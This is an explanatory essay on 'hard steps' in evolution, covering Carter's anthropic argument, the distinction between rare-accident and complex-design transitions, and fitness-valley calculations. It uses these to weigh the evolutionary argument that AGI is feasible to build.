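# Chance-event and intrinsic-complexity hard steps in evolution, and what they say about the difficulty of AGI

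## What is a hard step in evolution, and what has it to do with AI?

A hard step is a change that life had to go through before observers like humans could exist, and that life on most Earth-like planets would never go through. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the idea in 1983 to explain why humans appeared so late in the Sun's life, and astronomers have since used it to argue about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere. The idea is also relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks, because one well-known argument for expecting AGI is based on the fact that blind evolution produced intelligence.

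Evolution works through mutations, which are random copying errors in the genetic information that a parent passes on. Fitness is how well the carriers of a variant survive and reproduce compared with others in the same surroundings, and natural selection is the resulting spread of fitter variants. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, calculated that selective advantages of about 1 per cent could bring about major changes in a few thousand generations, which for humans is under 100,000 years. By the same calculation, evolution on Earth took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have under steady selection towards humans. There was no such steady pressure, because selection favours whatever helps at the time and conditions keep changing. A change that later proves essential can therefore take a very long time to appear.

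Such changes can be improbable in different ways. One example is the origin of complex cells. Prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) are cells without a nucleus. Eukaryotes, the cells of animals, plants and fungi, are larger and contain a nucleus and other compartments called organelles. One kind of organelle, the mitochondrion, supplies most of the cell's usable energy. It descends from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell, an arrangement called endosymbiosis. The host was most likely an archaeon, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). In the simplest account, both partners were already working cells, and the only improbable part was that one bacterium got inside one archaeon and both survived. Biologists disagree about whether it was that simple. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions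 Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that swallowing another cell takes machinery that only eukaryotes have today.

The genetic code is a different sort of case. It is the set of rules by which a cell turns a sequence in its genes into a chain of amino acids, which folds into a protein. Molecular machines carry out this translation, and the genes that specify those machines are written in the same code. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026), the rules, the machinery that reads them and the feedback that keeps the two in step all have to fit together at once. The rules do nothing without the machinery, which cannot outlast its cell unless genes specify it. A chance meeting of finished parts would not have been enough, because the parts are of little use until they match.

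A chance-event step is a hard step that depends on a rare accident. The accident becomes more likely with every extra cell and every extra year in which it might happen, and once it has happened, little remains to be invented. An intrinsic-complexity hard step, or complexity step for short, requires many interdependent parts. The wait for it depends on how few arrangements of those parts work and on whether a half-finished arrangement is useful to the organism.

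### What counts as hard

A hard step is a transition needed for observers like us to evolve, whose expected waiting time, once its preconditions are met, is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates this with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with a dozen. It takes 42 throws on average, and a player with twelve succeeds about one time in four. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on both the process and the time available, and hard steps range from mildly unlucky to practically hopeless.

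By definition, a hard step must be necessary for observers to evolve, and its difficulty is measured only from the time its preconditions are in place. As far as Carter knew, a freely turning wheel has never evolved in any organism, but it does not count as a hard step because observers can do without one. Some transitions may have come late because the planet had to change first, and then happened fairly readily. These environment-gated steps are not hard in this sense, however late they came.

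### Carter's argument

Carter's argument that hard steps exist compares three lengths of time. The first is how long evolution would be expected to take to produce observers on a planet like Earth if nothing cut it short, which nobody knows. The second is how long evolution took here, about 4 billion years. The third is the time available, which Carter in 1983 equated with the Sun's steady hydrogen-burning life, about 10 billion years. Humans appeared roughly halfway through that life, which Carter found odd. The pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things and the life of a star depends on the weakness of gravity, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to be similar.

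Carter inferred that the expected time for observers to evolve is much longer than the time available. If it were much shorter, observers should have appeared early, under a young Sun, and he could think of no reason for the delay. If the two times were about the same, that would fit the facts, but only by a coincidence between unrelated quantities, which he considered implausible in advance. If the expected time is much longer, most planets never produce observers before their star gives out. On the few that do, nothing suggests that observers should evolve long before that point, so they would see a middle-aged or elderly star, as humans do.

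The same reasoning gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. If observers need *n* hard steps, and each has a small constant chance of happening per unit of time, the probability that all of them are complete by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*. If they are all completed, the last one therefore tends to come late. Carter's 2007 paper gives the average finishing time as a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable window, which leaves half the window after one hard step and a sixth after five. Because the Sun has half its life left, Carter concluded in 1983 that there had been only one or two hard steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in brain development. This surprised Carter, who had expected many. Later climate work shortened the window, since the brightening Sun may make the Earth too hot in about a billion years, and Carter raised the number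 to between four and eight. The individual rates cancel out of the formula, so the estimate is the same whether a step was hard because it needed a chance event or because it was intrinsically complex.

The weak point of Carter's argument is the claim that nothing could have held observers back. Mills and colleagues think the Earth's surface was unfit for humans, and for some of the ancestors they needed, for most of its history. If so, we should expect humans to have arrived late, and evolution may have proceeded fairly quickly each time conditions allowed. They offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. Carter had already faced a version of this objection, because large animals need oxygen and the air held too little of it until about the last billion years. The reply was that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have followed from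 a hard step. That reply is reasonable, but it makes Carter's conclusion depend on how hard particular transitions were, which the coincidence of timescales cannot settle.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Carter's argument uses the *lateness* of our arrival. The fact that life and intelligence arose here does not rule out that they are very hard to produce. Carter illustrates this with a farmer who is losing wheat from his barn and suspects mice or rats. He sets a trap and catches a mouse, which looks like evidence for mice until it turns out that the trap could not have held a rat. In the same way, the first inhabited planet that anyone examines is bound to be their own, whether life is common or vanishingly rare.

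This is a selection effect: observers can only find themselves where every step needed to produce them succeeded, however unlikely it was. It does not affect all traits equally. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, the researcher Carl Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. Nobody needs sonar to wonder about evolution, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we should expect not to see it, whereas we would see intelligence however hard it was to evolve.

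The mathematician Daniel Whitmire objects, in *Abiogenesis* (2022) and *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), that Carter mishandles evidence we already have. Whitmire argues that three heads in a row tell us something about a coin even after we have seen them, because what matters is how probable they were before the throws. He applies the same reasoning to the young, lifeless Earth. Life was nearly certain to arise there if its origin is easy, and had less than a one in ten chance if it is hard, so anyone who started with even odds should become more than 90 per cent confident that it is easy.

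The trouble is that nobody picked out the Earth before observers evolved here. If a thousand people each flip a coin three times and an interviewer speaks only to those who get three heads, every interviewee will report three heads whether or not the coins are fair, so the interviewer learns nothing about the coins. Getting an interview at all may still be informative, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) works out how much. If there are *N* suitable planets and each has probability *p* of producing observers, our existence supports a high value of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the probability that at least one planet succeeds. With a million planets, a *p* of one half and a *p* of one in a thousand both make it practically certain that at least one succeeds, so our existence does not favour either. A *p* of one in a billion makes the chance about one in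 a thousand, so our existence counts against that value.

Whitmire is right, then, that our existence is evidence of something, but wrong about how much it can show about a single planet. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, follow Whitmire's reasoning but count all planets. From our existence alone they get only a modest limit, that the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is above about 0.05. They then take a wide range of estimates for that number, discard everything below the limit, and find that 97.6 per cent of what remains lies above one, so they think it unlikely that humanity is alone in the observable universe. This second result depends heavily on the estimates they started from, since about three quarters of the range lay above one before they applied the limit.

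Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This rule tells observers to favour, other things equal, hypotheses on which more observers exist. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom compare a world where intelligence evolves on most living planets with one where it evolves on one in 10^1000. Self-indication favours the first by a factor of 10^1000, before any fossil evidence is considered. Its main rival, the Self-Sampling Assumption, tells observers to reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of some relevant class. If that class is "evolved intelligent beings", every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our own evolution is no evidence of how easily that happens. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will find it objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion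 from so little evidence, and Brewer and colleagues reject reasoning of this sort for that reason. Anyone who agrees with them has to judge the difficulty of the steps from dates, cell biology, and whether a trait evolved more than once.

### The usual candidates

Different authors have drawn up different lists of hard steps. Mills and colleagues surveyed them and found five candidates that come up most often:

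1. the origin of life;
2. photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which arose in the ancestors of cyanobacteria;
3. eukaryotic cells;
4. animals, whose many-celled bodies descend from cells able to swallow others;
5. *Homo sapiens*.

The genetic code is not listed separately here, which Prokopenko and colleagues regard as an omission. Carter's later list includes the code under the origin of life.

These five are on the list mostly because each seems to have happened only once. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that test in 1986. They also required that the trait depend on many genes, so that it would be unlikely to vanish without trace, and that it be necessary for intelligent life. Eyes fail the test because they evolved perhaps forty separate times. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which the same function arises independently in separate lineages.

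Uniqueness is unreliable evidence that a step was hard, though. Mills and colleagues give two other reasons a step might look unique. One is pre-emption, in which the first success removes the conditions for a second, as when established life outcompetes any new beginnings or humans crowd out their nearest relatives. The other is that the step happened several times, but every lineage except one died out and left no recognisable fossils. The steps on the list are therefore best treated as candidates for hard steps.

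### From evolution to AGI

The evolutionary argument for AI is older than most of this work. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible well before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the thought two premises, namely that evolution produced human intelligence and that if evolution can do it, people probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom take the second premise apart, and in their fuller version the argument runs as follows:

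1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

It follows that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long. Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The selection effect is a problem for the second, because we would see that evolution had produced intelligence on Earth even if it had failed on every other planet in the galaxy.

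They also consider a more literal version, in which engineers rerun evolution on computers, mutating and selecting programs until intelligence appears. They estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest machine of the time could perform 10^16. Smarter search could reduce the computation needed by a large but unknown factor. Hard steps would increase it, because a rerun that needed the same luck would have to simulate a great many planets.

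The third premise takes the argument from biology to engineering. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it needs some optimism about engineers, and that support for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary record. The kind of hard step also matters here. If the second premise is false, and there was a hard step on the way to human intelligence, the argument gives no reason to expect AGI soon. Whether that step is a reason to expect AGI to be hard to build depends on what made the step hard.

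If a step was hard because it required a rare meeting between two cells, engineers do not have to wait for one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so their builders need not reinvent the molecules with which cells handle energy. In their account of how intelligence could be hard, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path of small improvements leads to them. That is a complexity step, and if it describes the human brain, engineers face the same scarcity of algorithms. But engineers can use theory and planning, which, according to Shulman's slides, have helped people manage fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which evolution finds relatively hard. So even a complexity step may be much less difficult for engineers than it was for evolution. The degree to which a step's difficulty carries over from evolution to engineering can be called transfer.

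A step's complexity does not necessarily make AGI harder to build, either. The genetic code is as good an example of interlocking parts as any in biology, but programmers can ignore it because computers have their own codes and ways of reading them. A hard step is evidence that AGI is difficult only if AGI would need the same arrangement that was hard for evolution to reach.

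## How does a step that awaits a rare accident differ from one that needs a complex design?

A chance-event step took a long time because the event it needed was rare, whereas a complexity step took a long time because working arrangements of its parts were rare. Environment-gated steps are not hard, but they can look like either kind if we know only when they happened.

### Opportunities and odds

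The rate of a transition that happens at random is the number of opportunities per year multiplied by the chance of success at each one. An opportunity might be a birth, at which a gene can mutate, or a meeting between two kinds of cell. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate.

In cancer, a large number of opportunities can make up for long odds. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces the mathematics of hard steps to a 1953 model of cancer, thirty years before Carter's paper. A human cell typically turns cancerous only after six or seven mutations, each of which would take far longer than a lifetime to occur in any particular cell. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer.

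Biologists have watched an example happen in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews an experiment that has followed twelve initially identical populations since 1988. Their broth contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot grow on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after some 31,000 generations, but none of the others had by 65,000. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* puts the odds of gaining this ability at about one in ten trillion per bacterium per generation.

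An event with those odds would be unlikely in a flask, but an ocean full of bacteria would get through ten trillion births in less than a second. Wilbrecht (2006) reports in *Cosmic Chemistry and the Origin of Life* that the cell biologist Christian de Duve used this sort of reasoning to argue that "chance can be converted to necessity" if selection has enough possibilities to choose from, and that life is therefore probably widespread. His argument works only if the number of tries is large compared with the odds against each one. A transition is hard when the number of tries multiplied by the chance of success on each is tiny, either because opportunities hardly ever come or because nearly all of them fail.

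### Supplying the trigger for free

We can't tell which kind of step a transition was just from knowing which factor was tiny, and the waiting time is even less informative. Two transitions on the same planet could each have an average wait of ten billion years and still be different kinds of step.

One step is a partnership between a microbe in hot springs and a microbe in polar ice. Each feeds on the other's waste, so a pair stuck together would outgrow either alone. They live so far apart that they meet only once every five billion years on average, and half of those contacts last. The partnership therefore forms at a rate of 1/(5 billion) × 1/2 = 10^-10 per year.

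The other is a pump made from five proteins that already exist and do other jobs. It needs one particular mutation in each. Any cell with only some of the mutations dies without offspring, so all five have to occur at a single birth. Each occurs once in 100 million births, so the five occur together once in 10^40 births. The planet has 10^30 births a year, so the rate is again 10^-10 per year.

To tell the two kinds of step apart, we can suppose that the triggering event has already happened and ask how much evolution still has to invent. The partnership is a chance-event step by this test. If one microbe of each kind is put into the same drop of water, the pair has an even chance of lasting, so a handful of attempts will almost certainly succeed, and ordinary selection can then smooth out the arrangement.

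The pump is a complexity step because there is no comparable event to supply. A cell given one of the five mutations dies, and so does a cell given four. Only supplying all five works, and that requires already knowing the design.

The test needs a restriction, because otherwise we could describe any transition as a single event, the appearance of the finished thing. A free trigger therefore has to be something we can specify without specifying the design. "These two cells meet" qualifies, but a list of five exact mutations does not. Many cases fall in between, such as a single rare mutation that produces the whole transition, which is close to the chance-event end. The more details the trigger has to specify exactly, the closer a step is to the complexity end.

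Different changes would speed up the two transitions. If the hot springs began to drain into the polar sea, the partnership might form within a few years, but the pump would evolve no sooner. Doubling the mutation rate would not speed up the partnership, but it would shorten the wait for the pump by a factor of 32 (2⁵). The pump would also be much easier to evolve if a partial version were of some use, because selection could then keep the pieces as they arose.

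The citrate experiment was close to a laboratory version of this test. Blount and colleagues describe two plausible explanations for the single success. Either the ability came from one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it needed several mutations, and the earlier ones had to spread for reasons unrelated to citrate. Using frozen samples, they restarted the successful population from 16 points in its past and reran its evolution thousands of times. The ability reappeared only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. One rare mutation would have been about as likely from any starting point, so something in the population's history had made the ability easier to reach.

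Later work found that the ability to use citrate was slightly useful in the founding bacteria, but cells that had it would have lost out to rivals that were quickly getting better at living on glucose. Those improvements then made the ability harmful. Further mutations, some of them apparently adaptations to feeding on a waste product called acetate, made it slightly useful again, and only then could it persist long enough for refinements to make it very useful. So for much of the experiment, the citrate mutation would not have lasted even if it had occurred. The step needed a suitable genetic background as well as a rare event, but a few preparatory mutations are a much smaller requirement than an interlocking design.

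### When the planet has to change first

An environment-gated step has a rate near zero until the planet meets some condition, and a high rate afterwards. Oxygen is the usual example. Mills and colleagues estimate that the air has reliably held enough oxygen for permanent human settlement for only about the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history.

An environment-gated step can be mistaken for a chance-event step, because nothing happens for a very long time and then the new form appears. It can also be mistaken for a complexity step, because the long delay looks like the time evolution needed to put a difficult design together. The free-trigger test separates it from both if we supply the finished organism instead of only the trigger. In a chance-event or complexity step, the organism thrives because everything it needs is already there, but in an environment-gated step it dies, however good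 its design. A mammal placed on Earth three billion years ago, for example, would suffocate because the air had almost no oxygen.

Nobody can do this with real transitions, but biologists can look for a consequence of the idea. Mills and colleagues explain that when an outside barrier lifts, several lineages that were already prepared should cross at about the same time, whereas an internal obstacle tends to let only one through. Finding several lineages is therefore good evidence for an outside barrier. Finding only one is much weaker evidence against it, since the others may have died out, or the first to cross may have prevented them from crossing.

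### Easy steps that happen only once

Pre-emption, which *The Cosmic Zoo* (Bains and Schulze-Makuch, 2016) calls "pulling up the ladder", happens when the first success blocks a second. The newcomer may use up the available resources, so that later, clumsier versions lose out before they have time to improve. Charles Darwin used this idea to explain why life does not keep starting afresh, because today the raw material "would be instantly devoured or absorbed". The newcomer may also change its surroundings in a way that prevents a repeat. Life probably began without oxygen, which microbes later added to the air.

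As far as anyone knows, phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy, has evolved exactly twice. One form uses chlorophyll in large protein complexes, and the other a pigment called retinal in a single small protein. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) modelled how much energy each form could extract, per unit of protein and per unit of light, from near darkness up to roughly full equatorial sunlight. Chlorophyll did better on both measures below about a twentieth of the maximum light level, and retinal did better on both above it. However easily a third system evolved, it would start out inefficient and so face a better competitor at any level of light.

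They argue that the first form did not block the second because retinal supplies energy but cannot drive the building of living matter from carbon dioxide. Even a poor chlorophyll system could do that, so they infer that retinal probably came first.

The model makes a good case that the two existing systems would now shut out a third, but it gives much less reason to think that phototrophy was easy to evolve in the first place. The evidence for that is that phototrophy arose early and by two quite different routes. Pre-emption also doesn't always work. Bains and Schulze-Makuch suggest it for plastids, the light-harvesting bodies in plant cells that descend from captured bacteria, because an ancestral plant cell that already had one had no niche for another. But Mills and colleagues describe an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors captured a different light-harvesting bacterium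 only 90 to 140 million years ago, when plastids had existed for at least 900 million years. So pre-emption needs evidence of its own in each case. If it does explain why a step happened once, the step may never have been a hard step of either kind.

### Other ways of sorting the transitions

Bains and Schulze-Makuch sort major innovations by the role chance plays in them. Their categories only partly match the distinction between accidents and designs.

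| Category | How the innovation comes about | Expected pattern | Corresponding kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical path | Preconditions take time to develop, and the innovation then follows with little role for chance | Recurs wherever the conditions hold, by similar mechanisms | Environment-gated, if the precondition is a planetary one |
| Random walk | It is very unlikely in any given period and gets no likelier with time | Almost never recurs | Hard step of either kind |
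| Many paths | It takes many random changes, but many combinations of them work, in any order | Recurs, by different mechanisms | Not a hard step |
| Pulling up the ladder | A likely innovation destroys the conditions for its own recurrence | Happens once | Pre-emption |

The random walk in Bains and Schulze-Makuch's scheme covers both kinds of step, since such an innovation may need either one highly improbable precursor or a sequence of highly improbable steps. The partnership is an example of the single precursor. A long sequence is closer to the pump, at least if its stages are parts of one arrangement. They had little reason to separate the two, because they wanted to know whether complex life is common on other planets, and either would make it rare. They also counted how often a function has evolved without considering how it did so, much as one can estimate a coin's bias by tossing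 it many times without knowing any mechanics. Counting is a sensible way to find out whether a step was hard, but it can't distinguish the partnership from the pump, because each would be counted as evolving once.

Their many-paths category adds a condition to the definition of a complexity step. Eyes are intricate, but they evolved repeatedly because many arrangements of parts will form an image. A complexity step therefore requires a complicated product and working arrangements that are scarce or hard for evolution to reach. Bains and Schulze-Makuch reason similarly about the origin of life. They think a random walk is more likely if life's functions had to appear in one particular order. If a primitive metabolism could have led to a genetic system, or the reverse, there were more ways to succeed. They leave the question open.

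Hanson and colleagues divide steps by whether a planet can try again after failing. A try-try step has a constant chance of success per unit of time, so life can keep failing until it succeeds. A try-once step succeeds or fails straight away, and life cannot recover from failure. Their example is life on a young planet, which dies out unless it makes its surroundings habitable for the long term within a limited window. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add two more complications, dead ends and catastrophes that undo a transition already made.

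Whether a step can be retried is separate from whether it needs a rare accident or a complex design. The partnership and the pump are both try-try steps with the same rate. A try-once step might fail because a lucky event did not come in time, or because the necessary design was too hard to find in time. The difference between try-try and try-once steps matters mainly for calculating how the chance of completing all the steps grows with time. With *n* hard try-try steps, the chance grows as time to the power *n*. A try-once step adds nothing to the power because waiting longer does not improve its odds, so it can make observers much rarer without affecting when they appear.

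One of their variants does resemble a complexity step. In it, a species needs the right sort of eye, hand, leg and stomach all at once, the range of available versions of each part grows steadily, and new species combine versions at random. The chance of success within a given time then grows as the fourth power of that time, so a count of hard steps based on dates would count this one transition as four.

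The *General Introduction* to *Singularities* (de Duve, 2005) lists seven possible explanations for something that exists in only one form, from most to least probable. At the top is deterministic necessity, where physics and chemistry allowed no other outcome. Near the bottom, in Wilbrecht's account, are the "frozen accident" and the "fantastic stroke of luck". In a frozen accident, chance picked one of two or more equally likely options and life could not later reverse the choice, much as a country ends up driving on the left. This is not a hard step, because one of the options was going to win. In a chance-event step, the accident has to decide whether the transition happens at all.

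### If all mutation is random, is every step an accident?

One could object that the category of chance is too broad to be useful, because evolution works only with random variation, so the pump depended on luck just as the partnership did. Blount and colleagues list four basic processes in evolution: mutation, the reshuffling of genes, random drift in how common a variant is, and natural selection. They count all but selection as chance. A particular mutation may have a cause, such as ultraviolet light striking DNA, but nobody could have predicted it.

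Random variation can still lead to predictable results. All twelve *E. coli* populations evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. They also accumulated useful mutations in many of the same genes, although the exact DNA changes were rarely identical. Each mutation arose by luck, but the overall improvement was predictable because there were many useful mutations to find and selection kept them as they came. The "chance" in "chance-event step" has a narrower meaning, which is that the step required little beyond a single piece of luck that most planets would never have. The pump needed luck too, but only because so few of the possible combinations of mutations produce a working one.

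### Transitions that mix the kinds

The more serious objection is that real transitions rarely fit one type as neatly as the invented examples do. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argues that oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have been a very unlikely invention, and that conditions on the planet then delayed its main effect. There are signs that oxygen was released briefly as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but it built up permanently only about 2.45 billion years ago, after the surface had stopped using it up so quickly. If this counts as one transition, it combines a possible hard step with a delay caused by the environment. Bains and Schulze-Makuch similarly split the origin of complex cells into parts. They regard one cell living inside another as common, but cannot decide how improbable the eukaryotic system of gene control was.

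Splitting a transition into parts is the right response, and it also shows that the distinction is a matter of degree. Suppose that two kinds of cell merge once every million years, and that one in 10,000 merged cells acquires the further adaptations it needs before it dies out. The average wait is again ten billion years. But a planet that stays habitable for a billion years gets about a thousand mergers, so mergers are not scarce. This is a complexity step, even though it begins with an accident, because any single merger would almost certainly fail.

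Now suppose that mergers happen once in a billion years and one in ten succeeds. The wait is the same, but the rarity of mergers and the difficulty of what follows both contribute to it. Calling this a chance-event step or a complexity step would leave out part of the explanation, so it is better to give both numbers. Nobody knows either number precisely for real transitions, but biologists can look for evidence about each separately by asking how often the triggering event happens in living organisms and how much else had to be in place for it to succeed.

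## When is a complex design hard for natural selection to find?

We cannot tell from a finished organ how hard it was to evolve, because natural selection can reach some intricate designs quickly. Much of the difficulty depends on the intermediate forms. If each one is a little better than the last, selection spreads it and the next change starts from there. If the intermediates are useless or harmful, the population has to get past them by luck.

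### The eye

Eyes have evolved repeatedly, and a calculation by Nilsson and Pelger (1994) helps to explain why. *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* begins with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a protective layer above and a pigment layer below. It assumes that selection favours any change that lets the patch detect more spatial detail. Under that pressure, the patch sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows and a lens forms in it.

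*The Evolution of Complex Organs* describes an estimate of how long an eye takes to evolve that deliberately assumes a slow pace. In each generation, one feature, such as a length, a width or the density of a protein, changes by only 0.005 per cent. The full sequence takes about 364,000 generations, or a few hundred thousand years for an animal that breeds annually. Over that many generations, the changes compound to a factor of about 80 million, enough to stretch a millimetre to 80 kilometres. An eye therefore requires a great deal of change, but selection can produce it quickly because every small improvement in the image is useful.

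The estimate is limited because it starts with cells that already detect light, and it covers the eye's shape and optics but not the nerves that use the image. It is also a theoretical calculation, although people often describe it as a simulation. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a tool for varying the model's assumptions, and its preliminary results support the original figure. Even if the true time were a hundred times longer, it would be about 36 million years, which is short compared with the history of animals.

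### Taking away the useful intermediates

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues directly tested how much the route matters, using computer programs that compete and copy themselves with random errors. Each program was a string of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Each population had room for 3,600 programs, so each new program replaced an existing one.

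Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on numbers they read in got extra processing time and so reproduced faster. The simplest operation doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and writes a 1 wherever they agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, in coordination with other instructions that move numbers around. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

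EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, within about 16,000 generations. In the population studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Those 35 instructions did not come together at once, though someone who saw only that program might think they had to. Its parent differed from it by a single mutation, and 22 of the 35 instructions were also needed for simpler operations that had evolved earlier.

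The researchers then left one or two of the simpler operations unrewarded in each of 36 further environments. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, including at least one in every environment, so no particular simpler operation had to be rewarded. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations. Each of those populations tried about 21 million different programs, compared with 12 million in the original setting, but there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the ancestor's length.

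Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had stacked the deck by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that selection can build complex things, but the experiment does not show whether a particular transition in the history of life had useful intermediates, because the researchers chose which ones to reward.

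Some of the successful lineages also lost fitness along the way. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simplest operations and more than halved the program's fitness. Only two programs ever had this intermediate form. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared too, so the harmful change had been necessary. The same was true in two other populations. Evolution can therefore sometimes pass through a harmful intermediate, and the question is how often.

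### Crossing a fitness valley

A fitness valley is a set of intermediate forms between a starting form and a fitter one, each less fit than the starting form. Suppose a new function needs *k* mutations in a fixed order and only the complete set helps. Let *N* be the number of individuals, *u* the chance that a given mutation occurs at a birth, and *d* the fraction by which each intermediate reduces fitness.

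In each generation about *Nu* individuals are born with the first mutation. Each of them founds a family that shrinks, on average, by a fraction *d* per generation. Adding up the family's expected size over all generations, 1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² and so on, gives 1/*d* members in total. Each member has a chance *u* of producing the second mutation, so a first mutant leaves on average *u*/*d* second mutants. The same reasoning applies to each of the *k* − 1 intermediate stages, so complete sets arise in each generation at a rate of about

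*N* × *u* × (*u*/*d*)^(*k* − 1).

If *d* is 1, every intermediate dies without offspring and the rate becomes *N* × *u*ᵏ, which is why the calculated odds of the five-protein pump were so small.

With *u* = 10^-9 and *d* = 0.01, *u*/*d* is 10^-7. The table gives results for a billion individuals, the number in a few millilitres of rich bacterial culture, and for 10^30, roughly the number of bacteria on Earth.

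| Mutations needed | Rate per individual per generation | Average wait if *N* = 10^9 | Average wait if *N* = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^-16 | 10^7 generations | A few generations |
| 3 | 10^-23 | 10^14 generations | A few generations |
| 5 | 10^-37 | 10^28 generations | 10^7 generations |

At one generation a day, 10^7 generations is about 27,000 years, and 10^14 is about 270 billion years, roughly twenty times the age of the universe. The population in the flask can therefore manage two mutations but not three. The planet's bacteria can manage five, but a sixth would take 10^14 generations.

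The rate rises only in direct proportion to population size, whereas each extra required mutation makes the wait ten million times longer. The larger population has 10^21 times as many individuals, which makes up for exactly three extra mutations. Even this overstates its advantage, because its members belong to many species in different habitats. If only one species has the right starting point, only its members count towards *N*.

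### What the formula leaves out

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) derives the rate for populations that reproduce without sex. For intermediates that reduce fitness, the result is the same product with one more factor, *s*, the advantage of the finished combination. An individual with a useful new combination often leaves no lasting descendants, through bad luck, and *s* is roughly the chance that its descendants persist. If *s* is 0.1, the waits for rare combinations are ten times longer than they would be without this factor. The theory closely matched simulations of valleys with two and three mutations, except near one boundary, where its predictions were off by about 30 per cent.

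By assuming a fixed order of mutations, the formula underestimates the rate. If the mutations can come in any order and every intermediate reduces fitness, the rate is multiplied by the number of possible orders, which is 120 for five mutations and 720 for six. With both corrections, the planet's bacteria would need about 4 billion years to assemble six mutations. The formula therefore shows how steeply the difficulty rises, but a modest change in its assumptions can make a seemingly impossible transition possible but slow.

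More than one combination of mutations may also be beneficial. If any of *M* different mutations would work at each of *k* stages, a population crosses a valley with harmful intermediates *M* to the power *k* times faster. With a thousand options at each of five stages, the factor is 10^15. Weissman and colleagues say that very little is known about how many combinations of mutations are beneficial, so nobody can say how wide a typical valley is.

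The formula fails badly when the intermediates are almost harmless. A family carrying a harmless mutation has about one chance in *T* of surviving for *T* generations, but if it does, it will have grown to about *T* members and given the next mutation about *T*² chances to occur. Most successes therefore come from a few long-lived families. With *u* = 10^-9 and *s* = 0.1, about one family in 100,000 lasts for 100,000 generations. That gives the second mutation about 10^10 chances, so it occurs about ten times, and one of them is likely to survive. A harmless first mutant therefore succeeds about once in 10^5 cases, compared with once in 10^8 for one whose fitness is 1 per cent lower. If the design needs three mutations, the odds are one in 10^7 when the intermediates are harmless and one in 10^15 when each lowers fitness by 1 per cent.

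A harmful first mutation can also take over a small population by chance before the second occurs. For two mutations and the same numbers, populations smaller than about 1,400 individuals usually cross the valley this way, according to Weissman and colleagues' formula, but smaller populations also produce fewer mutations.

### Searches too long for any population

The valley calculation assumes that the finished design is only a few mutations away. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis et al., 2014) analyzes how long a population would take to find a new function in a gene *L* letters long. The search is feasible even for long genes if the time grows as a power of *L*, such as *L*², but not if it grows exponentially, because each extra letter then multiplies the time.

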